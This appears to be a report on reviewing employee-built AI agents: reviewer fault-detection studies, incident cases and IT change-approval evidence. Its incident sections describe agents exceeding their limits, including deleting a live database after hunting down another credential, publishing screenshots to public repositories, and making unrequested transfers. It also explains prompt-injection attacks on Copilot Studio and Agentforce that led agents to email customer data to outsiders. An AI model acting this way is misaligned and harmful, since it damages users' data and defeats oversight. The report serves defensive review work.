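Several of the checks described so far depend on a person to judge whether the help-desk agent's instructions fit its job, whether every user is allowed to see what it reads, or whether a passing test run opened records it didn't need. No published experiment appears to have measured how many faults people find when they review employee-built agents. Researchers have run such experiments on spreadsheets and program code, usually by planting faults and counting how many each reviewer reports. A careful reviewer working alone typically finds between half and three-quarters of the planted faults. Reviewers who don't know what kind of fault to look for can miss nearly all of them.

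### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are the closest precedent, because ordinary staff build them and companies depend on the results. The main experiments on reviewing spreadsheets are more than 15 years old, but they test how well people read, which newer software hasn't changed much.

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and tried to keep them from rushing. They found 63% of the errors working alone, and 83% after meeting in 20 groups of three. The whole gain came from pooling errors that members had already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had caught. The students were also overconfident about their individual work.

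In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008), 13 professionals who used spreadsheets at work, most of them accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students tried to correct 42 planted errors.

| Kind of error | Number planted | Professionals corrected | Students corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical, such as spelling | 4 | 17% | 11% |
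| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| All errors | 42 | 72% | 58% |

An earlier experiment with 228 students and a similar spreadsheet had produced an overall rate of 67%.

The professionals did worse than the students on one formula, which compared spending with a limit of 7,000 although instructions on the sheet made clear that the limit should be 70,000. Nearly all the professionals looked at the formula twice, but only 38% corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals may have understood the logic so easily that they didn't check the number.

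Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) used 97 errors that people had made naturally. The 33 human inspectors found 56% of them, a little below the usual rate for planted errors. Checking software flagged under 1%, although such programs had found 50–80% of planted errors in earlier studies. Most of the natural errors (84%) began in the builder's reasoning, which the software wasn't designed to check. Similarly, a scan of an agent's settings isn't designed to detect that the builder misunderstood, for example, the refund policy.

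### Security reviews of code

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that registered users for a website. The code had two planted security faults. It could write users' unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it scrambled passwords with a method that attackers can break. The researchers varied what they told the reviewers.

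| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| A request to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The request and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The request and a 7-item checklist written for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

A one-line request made a large difference, but the checklists added no significant benefit. Both lists had items relevant to the planted faults, yet more than half of the people with the shorter list still missed the password leak. The experiment didn't test a checklist without the request, so a list could still help a manager who wouldn't otherwise think about security.

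Years of professional experience made no significant difference either. A better predictor of finding the password leak was whether people said they considered vulnerabilities when writing their own code. One participant who hadn't been looking for security problems explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." An organization with several approvers can miss security problems in the same way if each approver assumes another has checked for them.

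More recent evidence also suggests that people rarely look for security problems unprompted. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 sessions in which developers worked with AI-written code. Only two participants caught security problems that nobody had mentioned. One noticed that the code took a user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were more security concerns. The sessions weren't a controlled test with a fixed set of faults, so they don't give a detection rate comparable to those from the other studies.

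### What a second reviewer adds

Individual reviewers in Panko's experiment found 63% of faults and missed 37%. If reviewers' misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss a fault about 14% of the time (0.37 × 0.37). Together they would find 86% of faults, and three reviewers would find 95%. Panko's groups of three found 83%, less than two independent reviewers would be expected to find.

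Reviewers' misses aren't independent, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 36% of the hard ones. One reviewer still finds 63% of all faults on average. Two reviewers together find 99% of the easy faults but only 59% of the hard ones, for an average of 79%.

| Reviewers | If misses are independent | If half the faults are hard | Panko's result |
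|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Two | 86% | 79% | Not tested |
| Three | 95% | 87% | 83% |

Bishop and McDaid's results support this explanation. They combined their students' individual results into every possible group of three. Each student found 58% of the errors on average, so if their misses had been independent, a group would have found about 93%. The groups' average was 81%. The students had worked separately and never discussed the spreadsheet, so deference to a confident colleague can't account for the gap. They had overlooked many of the same errors, including most of the clerical ones.

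A second reviewer is still worthwhile, particularly for the hard faults. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that almost all the benefit of team inspection comes from catching the kinds of errors that individuals find most difficult. An organization should therefore choose reviewers likely to notice different things. For the help-desk agent, a support worker and a security specialist would probably find more than two support workers. Each should write down their findings before seeing the other's. Adding more people with the same background, as an approval committee may do, would help less.

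### What lowers detection

People find fewer faults when they read too quickly or for too long. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) recommends inspecting no more than about 100 lines of code an hour and warns that detection drops sharply in long sessions. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password leak, and people with longer interruptions were less likely to find it. Spreadsheets also take longer to inspect than their size suggests. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), students in Panko's experiment needed about 45 minutes to inspect a sheet with only about 20 different formulas.

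When there is too much to review, many changes get no real review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined changes that AI agents had proposed to popular software projects. Of these changes, 84% had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents, though some people may have looked without leaving a comment.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied the files of plain-language instructions that tell coding agents how to behave in a project, which are closer to an employee-built agent. Of 2,870 proposed changes to these files, 71.9% received no substantive review. Most of the proposed changes (69%) were bundled with changes to other files, which divided the reviewer's attention. The sample included only proposals with at least one comment from someone other than the author, so the share without substantive review could be even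 higher among all such changes.

Reviewers may also miss faults because they don't know the work. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes earlier experiments in which accountants caught slightly more errors than business students, while experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones. The evidence on experience with the tool is mixed, though, because Bishop and McDaid's professionals outperformed students on formulas. A platform specialist reviewing the help-desk agent might accept an answer that calls a pending payment a second charge, but someone who handles complaints would probably recognize the mistake.

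A neat presentation can lead reviewers to trust a submission more than they should. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of proposed repairs for security faults. Apart from correctness, participants preferred repairs that were clearly explained and looked easy to install. Some also changed their choice when the researchers told them, falsely, that a person had written the other repair. The experiment measured preferences, so it doesn't show how often a neat presentation led people to accept a bad repair. Neatness is still weak evidence that an employee built an agent carefully, because Copilot Studio can draft the agent's instructions.

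### AI models as reviewers

AI models review very well when they have a precise written requirement to check against. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six current models on short programs, some with planted bugs. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. They wrongly rejected 3.7% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix.

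Models also do fairly well at finding known types of security fault. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review 89 pieces of code they had written, all with mathematically proven vulnerabilities. The models identified 70 (79%). Tools did much worse a year earlier, when *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot frequently missed critical vulnerabilities and commented mainly on minor matters such as style.

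Automated review tools score lower when they are measured against the issues human reviewers raised on real code changes. The tools tested in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) identified about 40% of those issues. The eight models tested in Kumar (2026), *SWE-PRBench*, found 15–31%, and they did worse when given more of the surrounding code. Both papers date from March 2026, so newer models may score higher.

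The lowest scores come from agent instructions. Yang and colleagues collected 1,962 concerns that reviewers had raised about instruction files and checked whether three AI review tools would find the same ones. The tools found between 1.3% and 3.9% of them, even with access to the whole project. They tended to comment on structure and missed concerns about whether a rule was true, necessary or up to date. One faulty rule, for example, required agents to use a version of a programming language that didn't exist yet. The test didn't count real problems that the tools found and people had missed, so it measures agreement with human reviewers better than it measures usefulness.

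Organizations could try to close this gap by giving the model a detailed review procedure. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) tested one that Kwon had built. The first experiment used only five files, mostly code that controls what AI agents may do. One quality-assurance engineer, who wasn't independent of the author team, identified all eight faults in the answer key. The model fully identified two of them using the procedure, and identified none when simply asked to find defects.

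That advantage disappeared when Kwon repeated the test in separate sessions, with a grader who didn't know which method had produced each review. The structured reviews scored 6 out of 24 and the plain ones 5 out of 24. Kwon then ran a larger test of 184 reviews with two models, fixing the design in advance. The structured procedure again did no better than a one-sentence request, though it was far longer, and its length may have hidden some benefit of its structure. The more capable model found about 17 percentage points more of the faults than the smaller one under the stricter of two scoring methods, but the difference was uncertain under the looser one. On this evidence, an organization should try a stronger model before it writes an elaborate review prompt.

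An AI review can also change how people review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and had 29 experienced developers review them. Some started with a ChatGPT review, which on average identified 42% of the issues. Reviewers found a median of 50% of the issues with or without the ChatGPT review, and having it saved no time. Those who had it kept 89% of its comments and looked mainly at the code those comments covered.

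ChatGPT has improved greatly since then, but the finding about people's attention probably still holds. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code themselves before reading the AI's comments. For the help-desk agent, the support worker could write down concerns before opening an AI report on the agent's instructions.

### How far these results apply to agents

An agent's settings and instructions are usually shorter than a program, which should help reviewers find faults. Bishop and McDaid found that people who inspected more of the spreadsheet's cells corrected more errors, and differences in coverage accounted for about 64% of the variation in their scores. A reviewer can open every tool and read every instruction in the help-desk agent within an hour. People who know what to look for may well find more than 63% of the faults visible in the settings, such as the use of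 Dana's credentials.

Faults in behavior are likely to be harder to find, because no document lists everything the agent will do. The reviewer also has to notice what the instructions leave out, and *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites research showing that people have difficulty recognizing omissions. For example, a reviewer may not notice that the instructions never mention customers who share a name.

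The closest thing to a direct test is a classroom exercise described in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026). Cybersecurity students reviewed three add-ons for AI agents and had to approve each one, require changes or reject it. The code was harmless, but the written instructions and settings were risky. One add-on told the agent to treat related follow-up actions as already approved. The students needed guidance to look beyond the code to what they were authorizing the agent to do. Eleven of the 22 students completed surveys before and after the exercise, and they reported more confidence afterwards. Wen and colleagues didn't report how many risks the students found, and confidence is a poor substitute for that count because reviewers can be overconfident, as Panko's students were.

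Reviewing would be easier if builders wrote down what the agent should do, what it must never do and what evidence supports both. Gao, Li and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) with 15 people who reviewed software changes prepared with AI agents. With ordinary materials, reviewers gave the correct risk label in 15 of 37 cases. With a structured package that applied the project's risk rules to each change, they did in 37 of 38. The researchers designed the package themselves, and it may have made the right label easy to look up. The result supports asking builders for structured information, but it doesn't show that reviewers would notice a risk the package left out.

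An organization can measure how many faults its own reviewers find by planting some in a copy of an agent. It could make a copy of the help-desk agent that uses invented data, set the database tool to Dana's credentials, delete the instruction about refunds and add a tool the agent doesn't need. Several reviewers would then examine the copy separately, without knowing how many faults it contains. Comparing their lists with the planted faults would show what each person missed. The organization could then write tests or set platform limits for the faults that everyone missed.

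## Incident reports and whether a review would have caught the cause

Experiments with planted faults measure what reviewers notice, but the researchers choose the faults. Incident reports show which faults have caused damage in real use. In most of the cases below, a reviewer could have identified beforehand the access that made the damage possible, but probably could not have predicted the agent's particular mistake.

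Few public reports concern agents that office workers built. Most of the reported damage came from coding agents, which professional developers use to write and run software, and the best-documented cases on no-code platforms are researchers' demonstrations. A coding agent can often run any command on its user's computer, whereas the help-desk agent has only the tools its builder gave it. But both can have excessive permissions, no approval step before a risky action, or access to stray passwords.

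| Cause of the incident | Could a pre-launch review have found it? | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the settings | Yes, by checking credentials and permissions | PocketOS's deleted database |
| Likely to appear in a test run | Yes, if the tester looked for side effects | Screenshots posted in public |
| A flaw in the platform | No, but it could have limited the damage | Copilot Studio and Agentforce leaks |
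| Arises after launch | No, only a later check could | Passwords saved in Claude Code's settings |

### Causes visible in the settings

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder spoke publicly about the loss, and *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) summarizes the case from The Guardian's report. The agent involved ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and used one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. It was supposed to work only in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

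When the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, it searched its workspace for another way to sign in, according to NHI Management Group's *AI agent secret sprawl exposes the real failure in runtime access*. It found a long-lived token, a kind of stored password, in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a delete command to the live system, and the database and its backups were gone within nine seconds.

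Rental businesses couldn't access their reservations, customer records or payments. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup stored elsewhere, so PocketOS permanently lost some recent data.

A reviewer could have found a working token in a file the agent could read and asked what it could delete. Testing the agent on its assigned task might have revealed nothing, because the trouble began only when a credential failed. Aembit, a security vendor, recommends that credentials for a test system not work on the live one, and that software check destructive requests separately. A reviewer of an employee-built agent can ask about the most destructive thing the agent's account could do and whether that account can reach the backups.

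Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused an outage of about 13 hours in a service that shows cloud customers their costs. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, Kiro tried to fix a bug by deleting a live environment and rebuilding it. Kiro had the same access as the engineer using it, and nobody had to confirm the deletion. Running an agent with its user's permissions is normally the safer setting, so a reviewer who checked only whose credentials Kiro used would have approved it. To catch the problem, the reviewer would also have had to ask whether Kiro needed all of the engineer's permissions.

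The Sears case is closer to the help-desk agent. Halamish and Tokarev report that an AI customer-service system at Sears Home Services exposed 3.7 million customer records, including content from conversations, through a publicly accessible database or data connection. A reviewer who checked only the agent's instructions and tools could have missed this, so a review should also cover where the agent's transcripts go and who can read them.

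Some agents lost money by running too long. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate bills of $47,000 from agents stuck in loops. One of those agents made 2.3 million requests to an outside service over a weekend. Another agent spent $4,200 in three hours because nothing was in place to stop it. A reviewer can notice that an agent has no spending limit without predicting the loop.

### Causes a test run would probably show

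In September 2026, researchers at Glow Labs reported that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) traces the leaks to an ordinary request by developers, who had asked their agents to prove that a change to a screen worked. The obvious proof was a screenshot attached to the proposed change on GitHub, a code-sharing site. But GitHub accepts those attachments only through a web browser, and coding agents work by typing commands. Some agents instead put the images in a public repository, a project folder that anyone can open.

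At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a repair to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records there. The security team didn't notice because the agent ran on the developer's laptop and posted outside the company's GitHub space. The images were still online when Glow Labs contacted the manufacturer.

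Glow Labs reproduced the behavior with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a harmless copy of the game Minesweeper. When the agent couldn't attach its screenshots, it reasoned that they had to be hosted somewhere else and "created a new public repo". A single reproduction can't show how often the leak happens, but it shows that the leak didn't require an attacker or unusual data.

A careless test could still have passed this agent, because the agent did what the developer asked and the reviewer of the code change could see the screenshots. The tester had to look for anything the agent had created elsewhere. A similar test for the help-desk agent would be to ask it to send a customer a file when its email tool can't attach one. It should report the limit and not look for another way to deliver the contents. It has far fewer ways around an obstacle than a coding agent, unless its builder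 has given it a general tool for web requests.

Glow Labs began notifying the affected organizations on September 9. It recommends configuring agents so they can't work unattended, and giving the security team control of that configuration.

Two first-hand reports from users describe agents that went beyond a narrow request. Halamish and Tokarev relate the account of a user who told Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position. According to the user, the agent also moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from one of the user's wallets to another. *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user's post on a Google forum, describes a coding agent that read a file of passwords, displayed the keys to several chat bots and used them to contact the messaging service Telegram. Tests with invented accounts might have exposed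 both problems if the tester had compared everything the agent did with what the request required.

### Flaws in the platform

On April 15, 2026, the start-up Capsule Security published details of two flaws, one in Copilot Studio and one in Salesforce's Agentforce. Both let an outsider steal customer data by typing instructions into a public form.

To attack Copilot Studio, the researchers filled in a form's comment field with text made to look like a system message, which carries an agent's real instructions. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) explains that the platform joined this text directly to the builder's instructions. The agent then looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to the researchers' address. Microsoft's safety software flagged the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway.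 A separate data-loss filter didn't trigger because the email went out through an approved Outlook action.

Capsule found the flaw on November 24, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it 52 days later, on January 15, 2026. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Microsoft made the repair on its own systems and customers had nothing to install. The official notice, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared a week after the repair. An organization that approved an agent in December could have checked every setting correctly and still had no way to learn of the flaw.

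A review could still have seen what the flaw would expose. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) warns about the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which a reviewer already checks when planning for a hijacked agent. An agent that could email only addresses inside the company would not have sent the data to an outsider, however the platform handled the form. A tester who planted instructions in the form might also have caught the problem, but perhaps only if the text was as carefully disguised as Capsule's.

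The Agentforce attack began with instructions hidden in an entry on a form for prospective customers. When an employee later asked the agent to look at the entry, the agent followed the instructions, collected other customers' records and emailed them out. Capsule found no limit on how many records the agent would send, and the employee saw no sign that it had sent any.

Salesforce called this route "configuration-specific" because customers could already require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, replied that approving every operation would leave "just a human clicking through the agent's actions". His objection is weaker if only outgoing emails need approval. Salesforce later fixed the problem and made human confirmation the default for email actions, according to Claw Times (2026). Before that change, a reviewer could have found that approval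 was off, so the cause was partly visible in the settings.

An earlier fix could have given customers false confidence. In September 2025, after another Agentforce leak, Salesforce stopped agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes. Capsule's attack used email, which that fix didn't cover.

Neither flaw has a known victim. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists Microsoft's status for the Copilot Studio flaw as "Not Exploited". Capsule had a commercial reason to publicize its findings, since it announced $7 million in funding and its own protective software on the same day.

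### Causes that arise after launch

Claude Code asks before it runs a command. If the developer chooses not to be asked again, it saves the approved command, often word for word, in a settings file in the project's folder. A password in a command saved this way ends up in the file, and is published if the developer later publishes the folder. A review done before anyone used the agent would not have found the password, because the command had not been saved yet.

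InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 passwords and keys in these files on public sites, and 1,160 more in places such as old versions of the projects. InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026) adds that Apiiro examined about 104,000 public copies of the file, and counts 1,122 files with real secrets, or about 1.1%. Another company, GitGuardian, found 31,088 different secrets, of which 5,343 still worked when discovered.

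An organization could catch this fault by scanning the file regularly and before anyone publishes the project. Scanning wouldn't catch every secret, because existing scanners had missed 215 of the leaked ones. Anthropic's documentation already advised developers to keep the file out of shared projects, but the software didn't exclude it automatically.

Agents can also pick up risky methods from one another. At one software vendor in the screenshot case, more than a dozen agents saved the public-posting method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand images and recordings. A review before each agent's first use would have missed the skill because the agents saved it later. If agents can save new instructions for themselves, the organization needs to compare those instructions with the approved version, as it would compare settings.

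### The missing configuration file

Some incidents fit more than one group. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November on a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the variables stored on the computer and leaked working passwords and access tokens for HR systems. It repeatedly read entire configuration files over 10 sessions.

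| Possible check | Would it have caught the problem? |
|---|---|
| Reading the settings | Yes, if the reviewer had looked for working passwords within the agent's reach |
| A test run | Probably, with the file removed and fake passwords in its place |
| Waiting for a platform repair | Unlikely to help, because the passwords would still have been within reach |
| Monitoring after launch | Perhaps by the second session, but after the first leak |

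The test would have taken little effort. In a personal experiment, Roleke planted realistic fake secrets in six software projects and asked several coding agents to look around and help with the setup. Every agent leaked at least one secret from each project on every run. The request gave the agents a reason to open configuration files, so the result doesn't show how often they would leak secrets during ordinary work.

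Checking the settings is still the better protection in this case, because moving the passwords out of reach prevents the leak whatever goes missing, while a test catches it only if the tester thinks to remove the right file. The help-desk agent's test set already includes a database that doesn't respond. To pass that test, the agent should also have to avoid opening another source instead.

### Cyera's collection of cases

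Cyera, a data-security company, published the largest of these collections. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records, dated September 2023 to May 2026, from incident databases, research, the security press and online discussions among practitioners. Using a series of prompts, they had the model Claude Opus 4.7 clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, and then they reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases, including 188 in which an agent did damage without an outside attacker.

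| Kind of case | Number | Share of the 218 listed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 30% |
| Poor access control or bypassed safeguards | 59 | 27% |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 | 14% |
| False or silently corrupted records | 23 | 11% |
| Exposed data or passwords | 22 | 10% |
| Financial loss | 19 | 9% |

These categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may appear in two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They also give the number of data exposures as 18 in one place and 22 in another, and they describe the 188 first as cases without an attacker and later as cases that involved companies' live systems. The shares are therefore only a rough guide to what the collection contains.

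The collection also covers much more than office agents and includes self-driving taxis that stopped and stranded their passengers. Halamish and Tokarev say that coding agents working without confirmation steps caused most of the deletions. They don't report how many of the agents were employee-built, or how many of the causes a review could have found.

Cyera sells products that address these risks, which gives it a reason to count cases generously and present the trend as alarming. In July, *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) described Cyera's blog series as highlighting the problem that the company's new product, Agent Guardian, was meant to tackle. This commercial interest doesn't make the cases false, and many have public accounts that anyone can check.

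Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise that they link to the spread of coding agents. More agents could produce more incidents even if each agent had become safer. Calculating a rate requires the number of agents in use, which the collection doesn't include. The study of Claude Code's settings files is unusual in having such a figure, but it covers only files that developers had made public.

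Case lists can also include events that never happened. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in the international organization's AI incident monitor, says attackers exploited the Copilot Studio and Agentforce flaws "in practice". The explanation is AI-generated and presents Capsule's demonstration as a real theft. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that the US cybersecurity agency listed exploitation of the Copilot Studio flaw as "none". Cyera also drew on OECD trackers, so its results depend on how well the later review removed such errors.

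Causes are harder to establish than events, because investigators usually reconstruct them afterwards. Halamish and Tokarev attribute a leak of Claude Code's source code to an agent that acted too fast for anyone to catch it, while InternetUA attributes it to an error in a software package. In the missing-file case, part of the evidence is the assistant's own admission. A model's explanation of its behavior can be plausible but wrong, so an investigator needs the record of its tool calls.

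Most harmless agents and many harmful ones never appear in any report. A survey figure in Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) suggests that public cases are a small fraction of the total. Even specialists can overlook an incident. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how a Claude model gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems and nobody noticed for months.

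Incident reports are especially likely to miss the faults most typical of employee-built agents. A company notices at once when an agent deletes its database, but if the help-desk agent shows Sam the fraud notes, Sam gets a useful answer and nobody has a reason to report it. Halamish and Tokarev expect poor access control and data exposure to be heavily underreported. Deletions make up a large share of their collection, which is a good reason to check what an agent can delete. The small share of data exposures doesn't justify checking what it can read any less carefully.

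## Change approval and failure rates in IT departments

Collections of incidents list what went wrong but not how many launches went well, so they can't show whether approval reduces failures. IT departments have long required staff to get approval before changing a live system, such as the program that takes customers' payments, and many record how many changes succeed and how many fail. Their experience suggests that approval by an outside committee slows changes down. Researchers haven't found that it makes changes fail less often, but their surveys could easily have missed a modest benefit.

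### How IT change control works

According to Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, many large organizations base their change approval process on the Information Technology Infrastructure Library (ITIL), which a British government agency developed in the 1980s. This process usually distinguishes three kinds of change. The examples below concern the customer database behind the help-desk agent.

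| Kind of change | How approval works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Approved in advance, because staff follow a routine, low-risk procedure | Giving a new support worker access |
| Normal | Someone assesses each change, and the riskiest go to a committee | Changing how the database stores refunds |
| Emergency | A few people approve it quickly and complete the record later | Closing a security hole that attackers are using |

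Anyone who wants a normal change writes a request that explains what will change and when, what could go wrong, what tests have shown and how to undo it. A manager can often approve a minor change. Riskier changes, which many firms call "major", go to a change advisory board (CAB), a committee outside the team that made the change. Its members ask about the risks, check that the change won't clash with another one planned for the same night, and approve, postpone or reject it.

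Separation of duties means that nobody can both write a change and put it into use without someone else's approval. It prevents one person from doing damage alone, whether by mistake or on purpose. In practice, a colleague's review, an automated release and a reliable log will often satisfy regulations that require this separation, though Puppet and CircleCI report that many auditors believe the regulations forbid programmers from releasing their own code.

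Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. It shortens a failure instead of preventing it, so it helps even with faults that every reviewer missed.

IT departments usually measure success by the change failure rate, the share of changes to live systems that cause an incident or that staff must reverse or repair. If a company makes 500 changes in a week and five fail, its rate is 1%.

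### What the DORA surveys found

DORA, a research program now at Google Cloud, surveys people who work in DevOps, an approach in which software developers and operations staff work closely together and release small changes often. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* published DORA's first result on approval, from a December 2013 survey of more than 9,200 technical staff. Organizations that required outside approval released changes more slowly. The approval made no difference to how quickly they restored service after a failure, and had only a "negligible effect on reducing failed changes". Teams whose members reviewed one another's work performed better.

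DORA studied the question again in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, which surveyed almost 1,000 people. Respondents reported how often their organization released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, how long it took to restore service, and what share of changes failed. DORA used these answers to sort respondents into low, medium, high and elite performers.

| What respondents said about approval | What DORA found |
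|---|---|
| A CAB or senior manager must approve significant changes | 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, with no evidence of a lower change failure rate |
| The team clearly understands how to get a change approved | 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers |

DORA considered a process clear if team members knew every step from submission to acceptance and were confident they could get through it in good time. An organization might therefore improve its results by explaining its existing process better, without removing any approvals.

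The survey also supported an explanation of how approval could make releases riskier. When every release needs several approvals, teams release less often and put more into each release. A larger release has more parts that can fail, and a failure does more damage.

The 2.6 figure partly reflects how the measures are defined. One of the four is the time between finishing a change and putting it into use, which includes any wait for approval, so a board would make an organization look worse on that measure even if it prevented every failure.

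The result for failures is also less informative than it seems. The 2019 survey recorded failure rates in ranges, the lowest of which was 0–15%, and the median answer fell in that range for every group except the low performers. If a board had cut failures from 4% to 2%, the survey answers would have stayed the same. In the 2014 survey, the failure rate didn't correlate strongly with any practice, including automated testing. That doesn't show that testing is useless, and the same caution applies to the finding about outside approval.

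A large benefit from outside approval would have been easier to detect than a small one. Organizations with outside approval were more likely to be low performers, and the median low performer reported that 46–60% of its changes failed.

The 2019 report describes the earlier research as finding that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated" with failure rates, which would mean that more approval went with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because Jez Humble, a co-author of both reports, wrote in Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report Is Here* (2014) that outside approval did "almost nothing to improve stability".

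DORA's guidance still relies on the 2019 finding, and its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) has no chapter on change approval. In 2024, DORA added a second measure of failure, the share of releases that were unplanned repairs, because the change failure rate still didn't fit well with its other measures (RedMonk, 2025).

### The Financial Conduct Authority's review

For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, analyzed over one million changes that a sample of firms had made to live systems in 2019. It also reviewed 20,000 incidents, sent out questionnaires and held workshops, according to a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021).

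Only 1.6% of the changes caused incidents, 13,767 in total. Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives a rate of 3.8% for major changes and 1.5% for emergency changes. Failed changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers, but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity.

Change advisory boards (CABs) approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. *Implementing Technology Change* (Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, 2021) reports that some went a full year without rejecting any. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) suggested that these boards might be acting as "flight control", which would mean they scheduled changes and kept them from conflicting but did little to check their quality.

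Most firms told the FCA they were confident they could assess the risks of major changes. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) suggests that they were probably overconfident, and describes a tendency toward rubber-stamping.

Emergency changes often skip the usual checks, but their low failure rate does not necessarily mean that review adds nothing. The FCA suggested that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that an incident may already be open when they make the change. In that case, firms might not record a failed repair as a new incident.

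Some of the FCA's findings supported oversight. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes. So did firms that released changes more frequently. Heavy reliance on manual review, however, was among the practices that contributed to failure. Workshop participants also stressed the value of well-tested rollback plans, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

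These comparisons between firms rest on a small sample. The million changes appear to come from only about 24 firms, based on Out-Law's average of about 80 customer-facing incidents per firm. Moyle and colleagues add that the factors behind success tend to occur together. A firm with modern systems can release small changes more easily and may also have better managers, so it is hard to tell which of these prevented incidents.

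### Forrester's distinction

In *The New Change Management*, the research and advisory company Forrester separately measured how well organizations controlled changes and whether a change advisory board (CAB) reviewed all of them. Effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, meaning that systems were working more of the time. Sending every change to a CAB regardless of risk did not correlate with availability, business results or the change failure rate.

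This is compatible with DORA's results. Forrester points out that DORA compared central approval with approval closer to the team, and didn't test whether organizations need a change process at all. Neither body of research supports abolishing the board without replacing it.

Forrester's positive finding also needs some caution, because Forrester gives no sample size and people whose systems rarely fail are likely to describe their change management as effective, whatever it consists of. The finding about boards is less open to this second problem, because respondents can report whether every change goes to a CAB without judging how good the CAB is.

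### Other explanations for the figures

A board that approves over 90% of requests may not be scrutinizing them, or it may be receiving well-prepared requests. The FCA's two main figures aren't enough to tell which. For example, two boards could each review 1,000 major changes and reject 80, even if one rejects requests at random and the other is good at recognizing faults.

| | Random board | Skilled board |
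|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes among the 1,000 | 38 | 75 |
| Faulty changes the board rejects | 3 | 40 |
| Faulty changes it approves | 35 | 35 |
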